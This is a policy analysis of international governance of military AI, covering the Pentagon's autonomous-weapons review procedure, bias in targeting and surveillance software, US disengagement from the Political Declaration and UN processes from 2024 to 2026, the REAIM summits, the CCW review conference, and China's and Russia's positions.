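Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence applications, without specifying how senior they should be or what they should check. The Pentagon's directive specifies both, but only for autonomous weapons. The procedure described here comes from the directive's January 2023 text. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding,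 compressed testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

Officials first have to decide whether a weapon needs the review. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and the munition attacks only those, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. If the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a "specific target group" under the directive. The same munition could be in either category, depending on how it is used.

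The other exemptions mostly cover defensive uses. A ship may use a supervised system to shoot down incoming missiles, for instance, and similar systems may protect bases and uncrewed vehicles, as long as the targets are objects, not people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming, are also exempt.

A weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. At each stage, the three officials must verify seven things.

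| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations show that they can, with the actual controls, training and tactics |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, or to stop or ask for input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate check |
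| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have adequate training on the weapon's limits |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand them, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
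| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Deployment and use are consistent with the principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The early review is useful because changing a design is cheaper than changing a finished weapon. But the reviewers do not separately recheck the risk to non-targets before fielding, although the legal review and the tests should cover much of it. After fielding, commanders need specific approval before they use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. They could not, for example, turn a missile-defence system into an attack weapon on their own authority. This requirement partly covers the use of weapons, which measure C leaves out.

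None of the checks requires a person to approve each strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists the belief that US policy requires a "human in the loop" as a myth about the directive. The officials have to judge whether people have enough influence over how, when and where the weapon attacks. The Senate committee's draft would put the review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control.

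The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under a law summarised by AGORA, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons, the weapon involved and how long the waiver should last. This makes it harder to use waivers quietly, though the committees need not publish what they learn.

It is difficult to judge how well the procedure works because the Pentagon has disclosed little about its use. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a Pentagon official, asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had since been reviewed, declined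 to discuss individual systems. The department was still disclosing little that October, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Other governments in the oversight group could study the flowchart, but they would have learned more from a real case, even one that was rejected.

A small ministry without three under secretaries could still copy the written checks, the two decision points and the rule that officials with different responsibilities must all agree. It would also need to apply them to systems other than weapons, because the directive does not cover the tank program when it is used only to advise an analyst, and that use might well count as a high-consequence application under measure C.

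### Unintended bias in targeting and surveillance

Measure D concerns unintended bias, not the distinctions a targeting program is designed to make, such as between tanks and tractors. For example, a program may make more mistakes about one group of people because they rarely appear in its training data, or because it has learned to associate their clothes or vehicles with fighters.

An average can hide this. Suppose a program checks 1,000 civilian vehicles, 900 from the plains and 100 from hill villages, and wrongly flags 1% of the plains vehicles and 8% of the hill vehicles. That makes 17 false alarms, or 1.7% overall, which may look acceptable, but a hill vehicle is eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Testers would find the problem only if they decided beforehand to measure the groups separately, and they would need enough hill vehicles in the trial to get a reliable figure.

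Once they find it, the engineers can collect more footage from the hills or set the program to require stronger evidence before it flags a vehicle. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but causes the program to miss more fighters, so a commander has to take part in the decision. If neither works, the ministry can keep the program out of the hills.

Surveillance programs can have a bias that tests fail to reveal. For example, a program might learn to spot suspicious behaviour from records of past arrests. If patrols mostly visited one district, most of the arrests will have happened there, and the program will send patrols back. The further arrests they make there then become training data for the next version. Testing the program against the same records would make it look accurate. Someone has to ask how the records came about, and a local officer or an interpreter may be better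 placed to do this than an engineer.

In its 2025 submission to the UN, Austria argued that states need safeguards against algorithmic bias in decision-support systems too. This matters because an analyst who trusts the software too much will pass its bias on to the people planning the strike.

### What the group leaders have said

The leaders' known public statements reveal little about what happened in the meetings. Canada and Germany confirmed their roles in statements to the UN. The UN's June 2025 report of governments' views includes none from Portugal, but it left out replies that arrived after 11 April.

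Austria was slightly more specific in its 2025 submission, reporting that it and Germany had been helping governments share best practices, including on formulating policy. This confirms that the oversight group did some work after the plenary. Austria did not say which governments took part, how often they met or whether any of them changed a procedure as a result.

The same submission restated Austria's support for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Austria reconciles this with its support for exchanges of experience partly by treating the two as answers to different problems, since the exchanges concern military AI as a whole, including cyber defence, intelligence and decision support. It also expects the various forums to contribute to an emerging set of agreed norms.

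Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva, made a similar case at a regional security meeting in April 2026. He argued that "one single forum is not enough", particularly for military AI in the broad sense (Kmentt, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). He named the Geneva talks, the UN General Assembly and the UN Human Rights Council as places where Austria was active. He did not mention the Declaration, but this may mean little because his subject was autonomous weapons. He valued the General Assembly because every UN member can take part, including states that will never build these weapons but may face them, since he expected them to be cheap and to spread easily.

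Like Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed the Declaration, and they joined Austria in proposing the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

The two positions are consistent, but they conflict in one practical way. In the oversight group, Austria can help another government carry out a better legal review, but that government still decides for itself how much human control is enough. Austria wants a treaty because it does not think each state should make this decision for itself. Its work in the group could also give the United States an argument against a treaty, as treaty supporters had feared. Austria has evidently decided the risk is worth taking, perhaps because armed forces are already using these systems and a treaty could take years. Kmentt hoped the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would agree on the way forward at their Review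 Conference in November 2026, with the Geneva group's draft as the basis for negotiations.

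## Other forums and the change in US policy, September 2024 to December 2026

In September 2024 the United States supported almost every international effort on military AI short of a treaty. By the end of 2026 it had voted against the UN's work on the subject, skipped the first UN exchange devoted to it and declined to back the third REAIM text. The effect of this change on the Declaration is harder to establish, because US officials seem to have stopped mentioning it.

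### Seoul and New York, late 2024

The second REAIM summit opened in Seoul on 9 September 2024. It produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text that 63 states endorsed, including the United States but not China. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the Blueprint "modest". The Blueprint mostly set out principles and left later summits to put them into practice.

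REAIM and the Declaration didn't conflict at this point, and a defence ministry could easily take part in both.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started REAIM, then took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In Resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the resolution, less than four weeks before President Trump took office.

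Only 31 states sent the Secretary-General their views, compared with 73 when he asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*, think governments may have less developed positions on military AI as a whole. If so, that is also a reason to exchange practices.

### The United States turns against the UN track

The new US administration's reply to the Secretary-General still promotes the Declaration, and much of it could have been written under the previous administration. Its description of AI closely follows the Declaration's November 2023 wording, including "generating recommendations" as the last example. It summarises the ten measures as covering "oversight, accountability, and technical assurance", which are the subjects of the three working groups.

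Elsewhere in the reply, the United States dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters prefer, as a political slogan, and promised to resist restrictions on legitimate innovation. But it promised to "robustly engage" in multilateral discussions of military AI, including those of the Geneva expert group. It referred to the Declaration's forum in the past tense, as one it had "created", and did not mention the second plenary planned for that year.

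By autumn, the promise to engage had narrowed considerably. The US *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 27 October, called efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" counterproductive. The United States offered to work with other countries "to foster innovation" while resisting unnecessary restrictions. It again claimed to set the "gold standard" for responsible military use, but no longer mentioned a forum where other governments could learn about it.

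On 6 November, the committee approved a second Dutch and South Korean resolution by 166 to 5 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 to 5 with five abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

The resolution's main practical step, a small one, was to convene three days of informal talks in Geneva, open to every UN member as well as companies, academics and campaigners. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a factual summary afterwards. The United States objected to where this might lead. Its *Explanation of vote* warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and over American troops. The Secretary-General had given some grounds for this worry by recommending that states take steps towards a dedicated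 UN process on military AI.

In the same explanation, the United States said that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The Declaration's forum fits that description, but the US diplomats did not name it.

Most of the Declaration's other endorsers supported resolution 80/58, which the United States voted against. Bruun and colleagues list 50 main sponsors of the resolution, and at least 37 of them had endorsed the Declaration, including Canada, Portugal, Austria and Germany, the foreign governments that led two of its working groups. Israel was the only other known endorser to vote against. The endorsers that sponsored the resolution evidently saw no contradiction between a small forum for exchanging practice and a UN discussion open to everyone, and Washington had seen none a year earlier.

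The same day, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States voted against it, as did France and Britain, according to the United Nations. France and Britain had made the same nuclear commitment that appeared in the Declaration's first draft, so opposing the resolution didn't necessarily mean rejecting human control. By contrast, France and Britain were among the sponsors of resolution 80/58.

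The administration kept to this line in 2026. In February the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over strong US objections, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel covers only civilian AI. The United States also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all members. Vestner and Cleobury's *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

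### A Coruña, February 2026

REAIM operates outside the UN, so it was a better test of whether the United States would engage in other forums. The third summit, postponed from September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 backed the summit's text, Pathways to Action, but the United States and China did not.

Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States took part, but with a much smaller delegation than in Seoul. Vestner and Cleobury write that the United States has not rejected REAIM the way it has rejected a UN role.

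REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), which the United States declined to back, addresses many of the same subjects as the Declaration, often in more detail. The table compares it with the Declaration's ten measures.

| Subject | The Declaration, 2023 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal review | An example of how to ensure lawful use | A recommendation in its own right; states also share their methods of review |
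| Testing | Rigorous, for defined uses, throughout a system's life | Also part of procurement rules, with certification where appropriate |
| Records | A state's own staff can audit methods, data and documentation | Audit trails, incident reports, and clear processes for reviews and investigations |
| Oversight | Senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | Clear chains of command; a named official, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
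| Human judgment | No general rule among the measures | Decision-support software should support human judgment, not replace it |
| Switching off | An example of a safeguard | No equivalent |
| Exchange | Discussions among endorsing states | Joint exercises, visits, directories of contacts and shared lessons, with roles for companies and academics |

Some of the recommendations in Pathways to Action are easier for a defence ministry to carry out, and for others to check, than the Declaration's. For example, "Appoint one official to coordinate this" is more specific than "take appropriate care". Pathways to Action also warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than methods of assurance, a problem the Declaration does not mention. But it is also non-binding, and it limits the sharing of oversight arrangements and review methods to what is "consistent with national security".

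There are two explanations for the drop from 63 supporters to 35. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign joint texts. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to support principles that the great powers might oppose. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

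Afina's explanation probably accounts for much of the drop. Two months earlier, 167 states had voted for resolution 80/58 despite US opposition, so fear of annoying Washington cannot have been overwhelming. But that vote did not commit any state to domestic changes, whereas Pathways to Action recommends changes to procurement, record-keeping and staffing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but afraid of being the only ones to accept them.

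This is discouraging for the Declaration too. Its broad support may have depended on the vagueness that critics disliked, and the working groups were supposed to make the measures more specific.

### Fewer testers and a faster timetable

Changes inside the Pentagon also affected its ability to lead on assurance, the subject where US officials had claimed a "comparative advantage".

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He described the cuts in his memo as eliminating redundant work. The office oversees the operational testing of major weapons and wrote the December 2024 manual on testing AI.

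Testing continued after the cut because the armed services carry out most trials themselves, but fewer people were left to check those trials, and presumably fewer had time to explain the manual to visiting officials from small ministries. An organisation that has just lost half its staff tends to drop optional work first, which here includes advising foreign governments.

The January 2026 AI strategy then changed what the remaining testers were supposed to achieve. In it, Hegseth set the 30-day target for deploying new models, treated testing as a possible "blocker", and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In June, Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

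Some people in Washington wanted firmer rules. While the Senate's draft defence bill was pending, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on Congress to include safeguards for safety, ethics and legal compliance. Congress can regulate the Pentagon without any international forum, and a US law would bind the department, which the Declaration cannot do.

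Other governments can still learn a good deal from the Pentagon. Its toolkit, manual and 2025 test guidebook contain more usable detail than most ministries could write themselves. A military that deploys AI quickly also learns quickly which tests were useless and which failures nobody expected, and other governments would like that information. But Washington's current priority is to get tools to its own troops, and a cautious ministry might not want to deploy AI as quickly, even if it copies the Pentagon's test plan.

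### The Geneva exchange, June 2026

The talks under resolution 80/58 took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association and to Vestner and Cleobury. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) says more cautiously that the United States and Israel "did not actively participate". Most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces did not actively participate either.

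Experts told the meeting about systems including Maven, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Nobody from the US government was there to explain how its staff had tested Maven, how much operators relied on it or what had gone wrong. The Declaration's working groups were designed for these questions, but it is not public whether anyone has asked them there.

In thirteen sessions, the delegates discussed topics from definitions to cyber operations and nuclear escalation, but spent only one hour on existing and proposed rules and standards. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary information exchanges. The delegates agreed on none of them, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The only broad agreement was that the talks should continue.

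Joris and colleagues, who work for human rights organisations, thought the delegates focused too much on the law of war. The data behind a targeting program may come from mass surveillance, for example, and human rights law governs how a state collects that data even if nobody uses the program in a war. The same criticism applies to the Declaration, whose ten measures cover bias, records and testing but not whether a ministry should have had the data.

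Vestner and Cleobury report that most states wanted a new UN process and many favoured an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. Several wanted it to focus on specific subjects, such as confidence-building measures (steps to reduce mistrust between armed forces) or the design of responsible systems. Such a group would duplicate a fair amount of the Declaration's agenda. It would include India, Brazil and other states outside the Declaration without asking them to endorse a US text, but officials would probably be even less frank there than at College Park.

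During the meetings, Kenya announced it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, and UNIDIR opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security. In November, a South Korean government website reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) that the UN had again adopted the Dutch and South Korean resolution. This was probably the committee vote, since the full General Assembly had voted in December in both previous years. The page is tagged "structured dialogue", which suggests the sponsors want something more regular than another three-day meeting.

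Several other forums took up military AI while nothing was heard from the Declaration's own. Their weakness is the opposite of the Declaration's. They are open to nearly everyone, but the country with the most detailed published practice, the United States, is absent or half-hearted.

### The November 2026 review conference

The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. That September it adopted a report by consensus. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the report a floor rather than a ceiling. Support at the General Assembly remained wide, with 163 states backing that autumn's resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states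 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The decision lay with the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Most states there initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States wanted five years to develop non-binding guidelines instead, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

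*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. On Friday the binding protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

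The conference therefore agreed to work on an instrument whose content and legal status are still undecided, and any one state can block the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the outcome as more talks without a firm commitment.

Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia in his title. The specific refusals he reports on the last night are Russia's, but he also describes the two countries as gradually weakening the text together. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak outcome to opposition from both. The United States got a result close to what it wanted without needing to cast the final veto.

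The US proposal is more relevant to the Declaration than the outcome is, because it shows that Washington still preferred voluntary practice to law. The proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines for autonomous weapons would have repeated part of what the United States had already written down in 2023. The proposal also suggests that the United States was willing to discuss such practice in Geneva, where Russia and China take part, so its objection to the UN did not extend to every multilateral meeting.

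### Dropped or kept in reserve?

Most of this record is consistent with either of two readings of US policy, that Washington has dropped the Declaration or that it has kept the Declaration as its preferred alternative to UN rules but talks about it less.

Vestner and Cleobury provide the clearest evidence that Washington has dropped it. They wrote in July 2026 that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the Declaration despite considerable support from like-minded states, but they do not say when this happened or cite an official. Horowitz and Kahn implied the same in February 2026, when they proposed that REAIM take over some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration. Horowitz had left the government by then, but he was a senior Pentagon official when the forum began and would probably have known if the work was still going on.

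No known US government statement from 2026 mentions the Declaration. One may exist in a technical manual or a bilateral communiqué, and a lack of public statements about a closed forum proves little by itself. The omission is more informative in the US explanation of its vote against resolution 80/58. The diplomats were looking for an alternative to the UN, but they did not mention this US-led forum with 58 members, as their colleagues had a few months before.

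The main evidence that the United States kept the Declaration is the 2025 submission, which presented the forum as an alternative to a new UN process. The later welcome for engagement outside the UN is consistent with this. The United States has also not renounced the Declaration or asked others to leave, but this is weak evidence. Renouncing a non-binding declaration would draw unwelcome attention and save no money, so even a government that had lost all interest would probably leave it alone.

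A bilateral agreement complicates both readings. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The administration is evidently willing to make political commitments on military AI and publicize them. It made this one directly with its main rival, without working groups or a plenary, on a principle that the Declaration's drafters had left out of the ten measures. "Involve" could mean anything from approving each strike to signing off on a weapon years earlier, so the agreement may change little in practice.

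Both readings were most likely true at different times. In early 2025 officials still regarded the Declaration as a useful answer to demands for UN rules. Later that year or early in 2026, they stopped working on it, without deciding to abandon the text. This explanation fits the submission, the later silence and the word "suspended", which implies that the effort could resume.

Another endorsing state, such as Canada or Germany, could convene the plenary. The US officials who planned the forum expected endorsing states to take turns hosting it, and the Declaration does not reserve that role for the United States. Without US involvement, Canada or Germany would have to find the money, staff and test expertise elsewhere, and both governments may reasonably have decided that those resources were better used on REAIM and the UN.

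## Why China and Russia stayed out

Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the Declaration, and neither seems to have publicly explained why. Each sent the UN Secretary-General its views on military AI in April 2025 without mentioning the Declaration. Outsiders therefore have to infer the two countries' motives from their votes and their statements about similar texts.

China is not an endorser, though some websites list it as one. It is not on the State Department's list of 13 November 2023, and Wang reported its absence at the time. The mistake probably comes from the REAIM summit in The Hague, where China joined the governments' Call to Action on the day the United States launched the Declaration.

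### Did anyone ask them?

At the launch in The Hague, Bonnie Jenkins invited "all states" to join, so China and Russia were formally free to do so. Russian diplomats were not present. There is no public record of US officials approaching either government individually, or of either asking to join and being refused.

US officials wanted to discuss military AI with rivals. Two weeks after the March 2024 plenary, Mallory Stewart gave Kimball and Giacomo an interview about arms control with China and Russia. Her bureau was trying to start talks with China on reducing nuclear risk, and was promoting responsible behaviour on AI bilaterally and in larger forums. That summer a White House official, Tarun Chhabra, said that all countries should commit to human control of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The drafters had removed this commitment from the Declaration,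 and asking China to make it was separate from asking China to join the forum.

It is also unclear whether either state observed the plenary, because the names of the 14 observer states are not public. Russia is very unlikely to have attended, given how bitterly its diplomats have complained about being left out of such meetings. China could conceivably have attended, since it sent delegations to all three REAIM summits, including two whose texts it declined to support. But no published account of the plenary mentions a Chinese delegation, and reporters would probably have noticed one.

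### What the two governments supported and opposed

The table sets out how the two governments responded to the main texts and votes on military AI.

| Text or vote | China | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Joined | Not invited |
| The Declaration, November 2023 | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Attended, declined | Not invited, because of its invasion of Ukraine |
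| UN committee vote on military AI, November 2024 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Against |
| UN vote on military AI, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Attended, declined | Called the REAIM summits "destructive" in June 2026 |

The UN entries for November 2024 come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and those for 2025 come from Bruun and colleagues. China probably voted in favour both times on military AI, although it could have been among the few states that did not vote.

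Chinese and Russian arms control officials met in Moscow in November 2025 to discuss military AI and found "a high level of mutual understanding", according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*. But the two governments' records are quite different. China attends forums outside the UN and rejects some of their results, while Russia criticizes the forums themselves and has also voted against much of the UN's work on the subject.

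### China's own programme

China had a position on military AI before the Declaration existed. In 2021 it submitted a paper on regulating the technology to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its envoy, Li Song, opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. In October 2023, two weeks before Kamala Harris announced the Declaration's first endorsers, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which covers both civilian and military AI and calls on all countries, especially the major powers, to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

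China's 2025 submission, printed in the United Nations report, lists five principles: prudence, putting people at the centre, "AI for good", flexible governance and multilateralism. Under multilateralism, China supports the UN's role and wants rules based on universal participation and broad consensus.

Chinese officials have hardly varied this message. Li Chijiang, who led China's delegation to the A Coruña summit in February 2026, set out the same five principles, according to the foreign ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament, made most of the same points at the UN exchange in Geneva that June, as summarised in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

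None of these statements explains why China stayed out of the Declaration. China may have objected to a forum led by the United States, disliked particular commitments, or wanted to avoid disclosing how its armed forces work.

### Was it the American forum?

China's stated principles fit this explanation best. China calls for universal participation under the UN, so it has an obvious reason to object to a text that one country wrote and that others must endorse before they can join the discussion. Endorsing states also undertake to promote the measures to the rest of the world, so China would have had to promote an American text a few weeks after launching its own.

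Export controls may have added to China's suspicion. When the UN committee voted on military AI in November 2024, China's representative complained at the same session that restrictions on trade in advanced technology kept developing countries behind. The Declaration's final text no longer mentions exports, but China could still have worried that the United States and its allies would make "responsible" use a condition for selling technology. No Chinese official seems to have publicly linked export controls to the Declaration.

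China has no general objection to signing texts on AI alongside the United States. It joined the Call to Action in The Hague and the Bletchley Declaration, which was released the same day as Harris's announcement. Lawder and Chiacu reported that it also reached an agreement with President Trump in November 2026 on human involvement in military AI. China negotiated that agreement as an equal, whereas it would have been one of dozens of members in the Declaration's forum, which the United States had set up.

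American leadership may explain why China rejected the Declaration, but it does not explain why China also turned down the REAIM texts in Seoul and A Coruña. South Korea and Spain hosted those summits, and the United States also declined the second text.

### Was it the commitments?

China's submission includes much of what the Declaration calls for, and Russia's papers include a surprising amount of it too. This table compares the documents by subject.

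| Subject | The Declaration | China, 2025 | Russia, 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Steps such as legal reviews to ensure lawful use | Comply with humanitarian law and other applicable law | Existing law is sufficient; legal reviews are important |
| Testing | Rigorous, throughout a system's life | Set up a "testing and assessment system" | Comprehensive at every stage, including in near-real conditions |
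| Training | Users and approving officials know a system's limits | Train personnel on AI | Only people who have mastered a system may operate it |
| Failures | Safeguards, such as a way to shut the system down | Assess risks early and reduce them | An operator can end a mission in an emergency |
| Records | A state's own staff can audit methods and data | Nothing specific | Rejects "traceability" as a term for the debate |
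| Unintended bias | Act early to reduce it | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Human control | No general rule among the ten measures | Relevant weapons stay under human control | Required, but each state chooses the form |

On human control, China's stated position goes further than the Declaration. Its defence ministry repeated that position in March 2026, in response to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI (China Daily, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). China's submission does not define "human control", which can mean many things. Still, China publicly asks for testing, training and risk assessment, so it would have had little trouble accepting the Declaration's ten measures, which are worded with "should" and "appropriate".

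The drafters had removed the nuclear clause from the revised Declaration, so it cannot explain China's absence. A similar clause may have mattered at the Seoul summit, where the text called for human control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately explain why China had declined the text. Experts cited by GZERO Media said that China had signalled support for human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct official commitments on nuclear weapons. Two months after the summit, Presidents Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording was narrower than the Seoul text, but it suggests that China did not object to the basic principle.

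Analysts quoted by Wang in November 2023 suggested that China objects to limits in general and is more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to restrict its military options. After the A Coruña summit, Jin Liang, a reporter at the state-run Beijing Daily, gave a similar reason for China's refusal to endorse the summit's text, writing that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it independently. Jin also mentioned doubts about vague phrases such as "responsible use", and a fear that the text would lock in the Western lead. These are a journalist's reasons for refusing a different and more detailed text, so they are only indirect evidence of why China stayed out of the Declaration.

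### Was it disclosure?

The Declaration requires so little disclosure that China could have endorsed it without revealing anything new. Taking part in the working groups would have been more awkward, because a Chinese official describing how the army tests a targeting program would have faced questions from American, Japanese and South Korean officers whose interest went beyond safety. Refusing to answer would also have drawn attention.

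China's submission to the UN is consistent with this kind of caution, because it describes no procedure that the Chinese armed forces use. Other governments gave some detail in the same report. Singapore explained the four principles it adopted for military AI in 2021, including a requirement for well-documented development. South Korea named the defence ministry offices and the committee responsible for its policy. Even Russia mentioned a 2022 concept paper by its armed forces on developing and using AI weapons.

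The UN exchange in June 2026 is a partial test of whether American leadership was China's only objection. If it was, China could have described its practice there, since it had asked for the forum and the United States did not attend. The published summary of Shen's speech mentions only principles. This is modest evidence, because the summary is short and diplomats often keep to principles at such meetings. Li had said in A Coruña that China would "maintain policy transparency", but a government can be open about its policy while keeping test procedures secret.

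China's choices at the REAIM summits support a combination of these explanations. It joined the loosely worded Call to Action in 2023, then refused the Blueprint and the Pathways to Action as the recommendations became more detailed. China seems happy to endorse general principles but unwilling to have other states follow up on them. American authorship was probably reason enough to stay out of the Declaration, and the prospect of questions from US allies would have made joining even less attractive. Dislike of the ten measures themselves is the weakest of the three explanations.

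### Russia's objections

Russia set out its general position on military AI in a submission to the UN in April 2025. It opposed discussing the subject in any narrow forum that left out most UN members and the main developers of AI weapons, including Russia itself. It also wanted states to agree on definitions before agreeing on principles of "responsible" use, a concept it described as Western, based on disputed criteria and unknown to international law.

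Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian diplomat, repeated the first complaint in New York that October. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025), he criticized "summits" where a small circle develops standards and then presents other states with arrangements agreed "behind closed doors". He was evidently thinking of REAIM, but it held most of its sessions in public, and his description better fits the Declaration's working groups.

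In a working paper for the June 2026 exchange, the Russian Federation (2026) asked who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is responsible. Russia suspected that the countries promoting the idea wanted "complete freedom of action" for themselves and limits on "undesirable" countries. Under the Declaration, every government judges itself. This is a serious weakness, but it also means that the text gives nobody the power over Russia that Moscow fears. The risk to Russia is less direct, since buyers and courts may start to treat practices as normal if enough governments adopt them.

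Egypt, a longstanding recipient of US military aid, made a similar complaint. In its 2025 submission, it warned against competing processes and wanted to bring the various initiatives under the UN. The objection is therefore more than an excuse used by America's rivals.

### How far Russia's votes support its reasons

Russia's mixed response to the UN's work on military AI casts doubt on whether it mainly wanted an inclusive discussion. In November 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted in committee against the first UN resolution on military AI. Five months later, Russia began its submission by welcoming the resolution's adoption. But its 2026 paper again objected to using the resolution as a basis for cooperation, because not every state had supported it.

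Russia also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2024. Explaining its vote, it called the text's goal unacceptable and listed ten paragraphs it had voted against separately (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). A year later it opposed the resolution that set up the Geneva exchange on military AI, although the exchange was open to every UN member.

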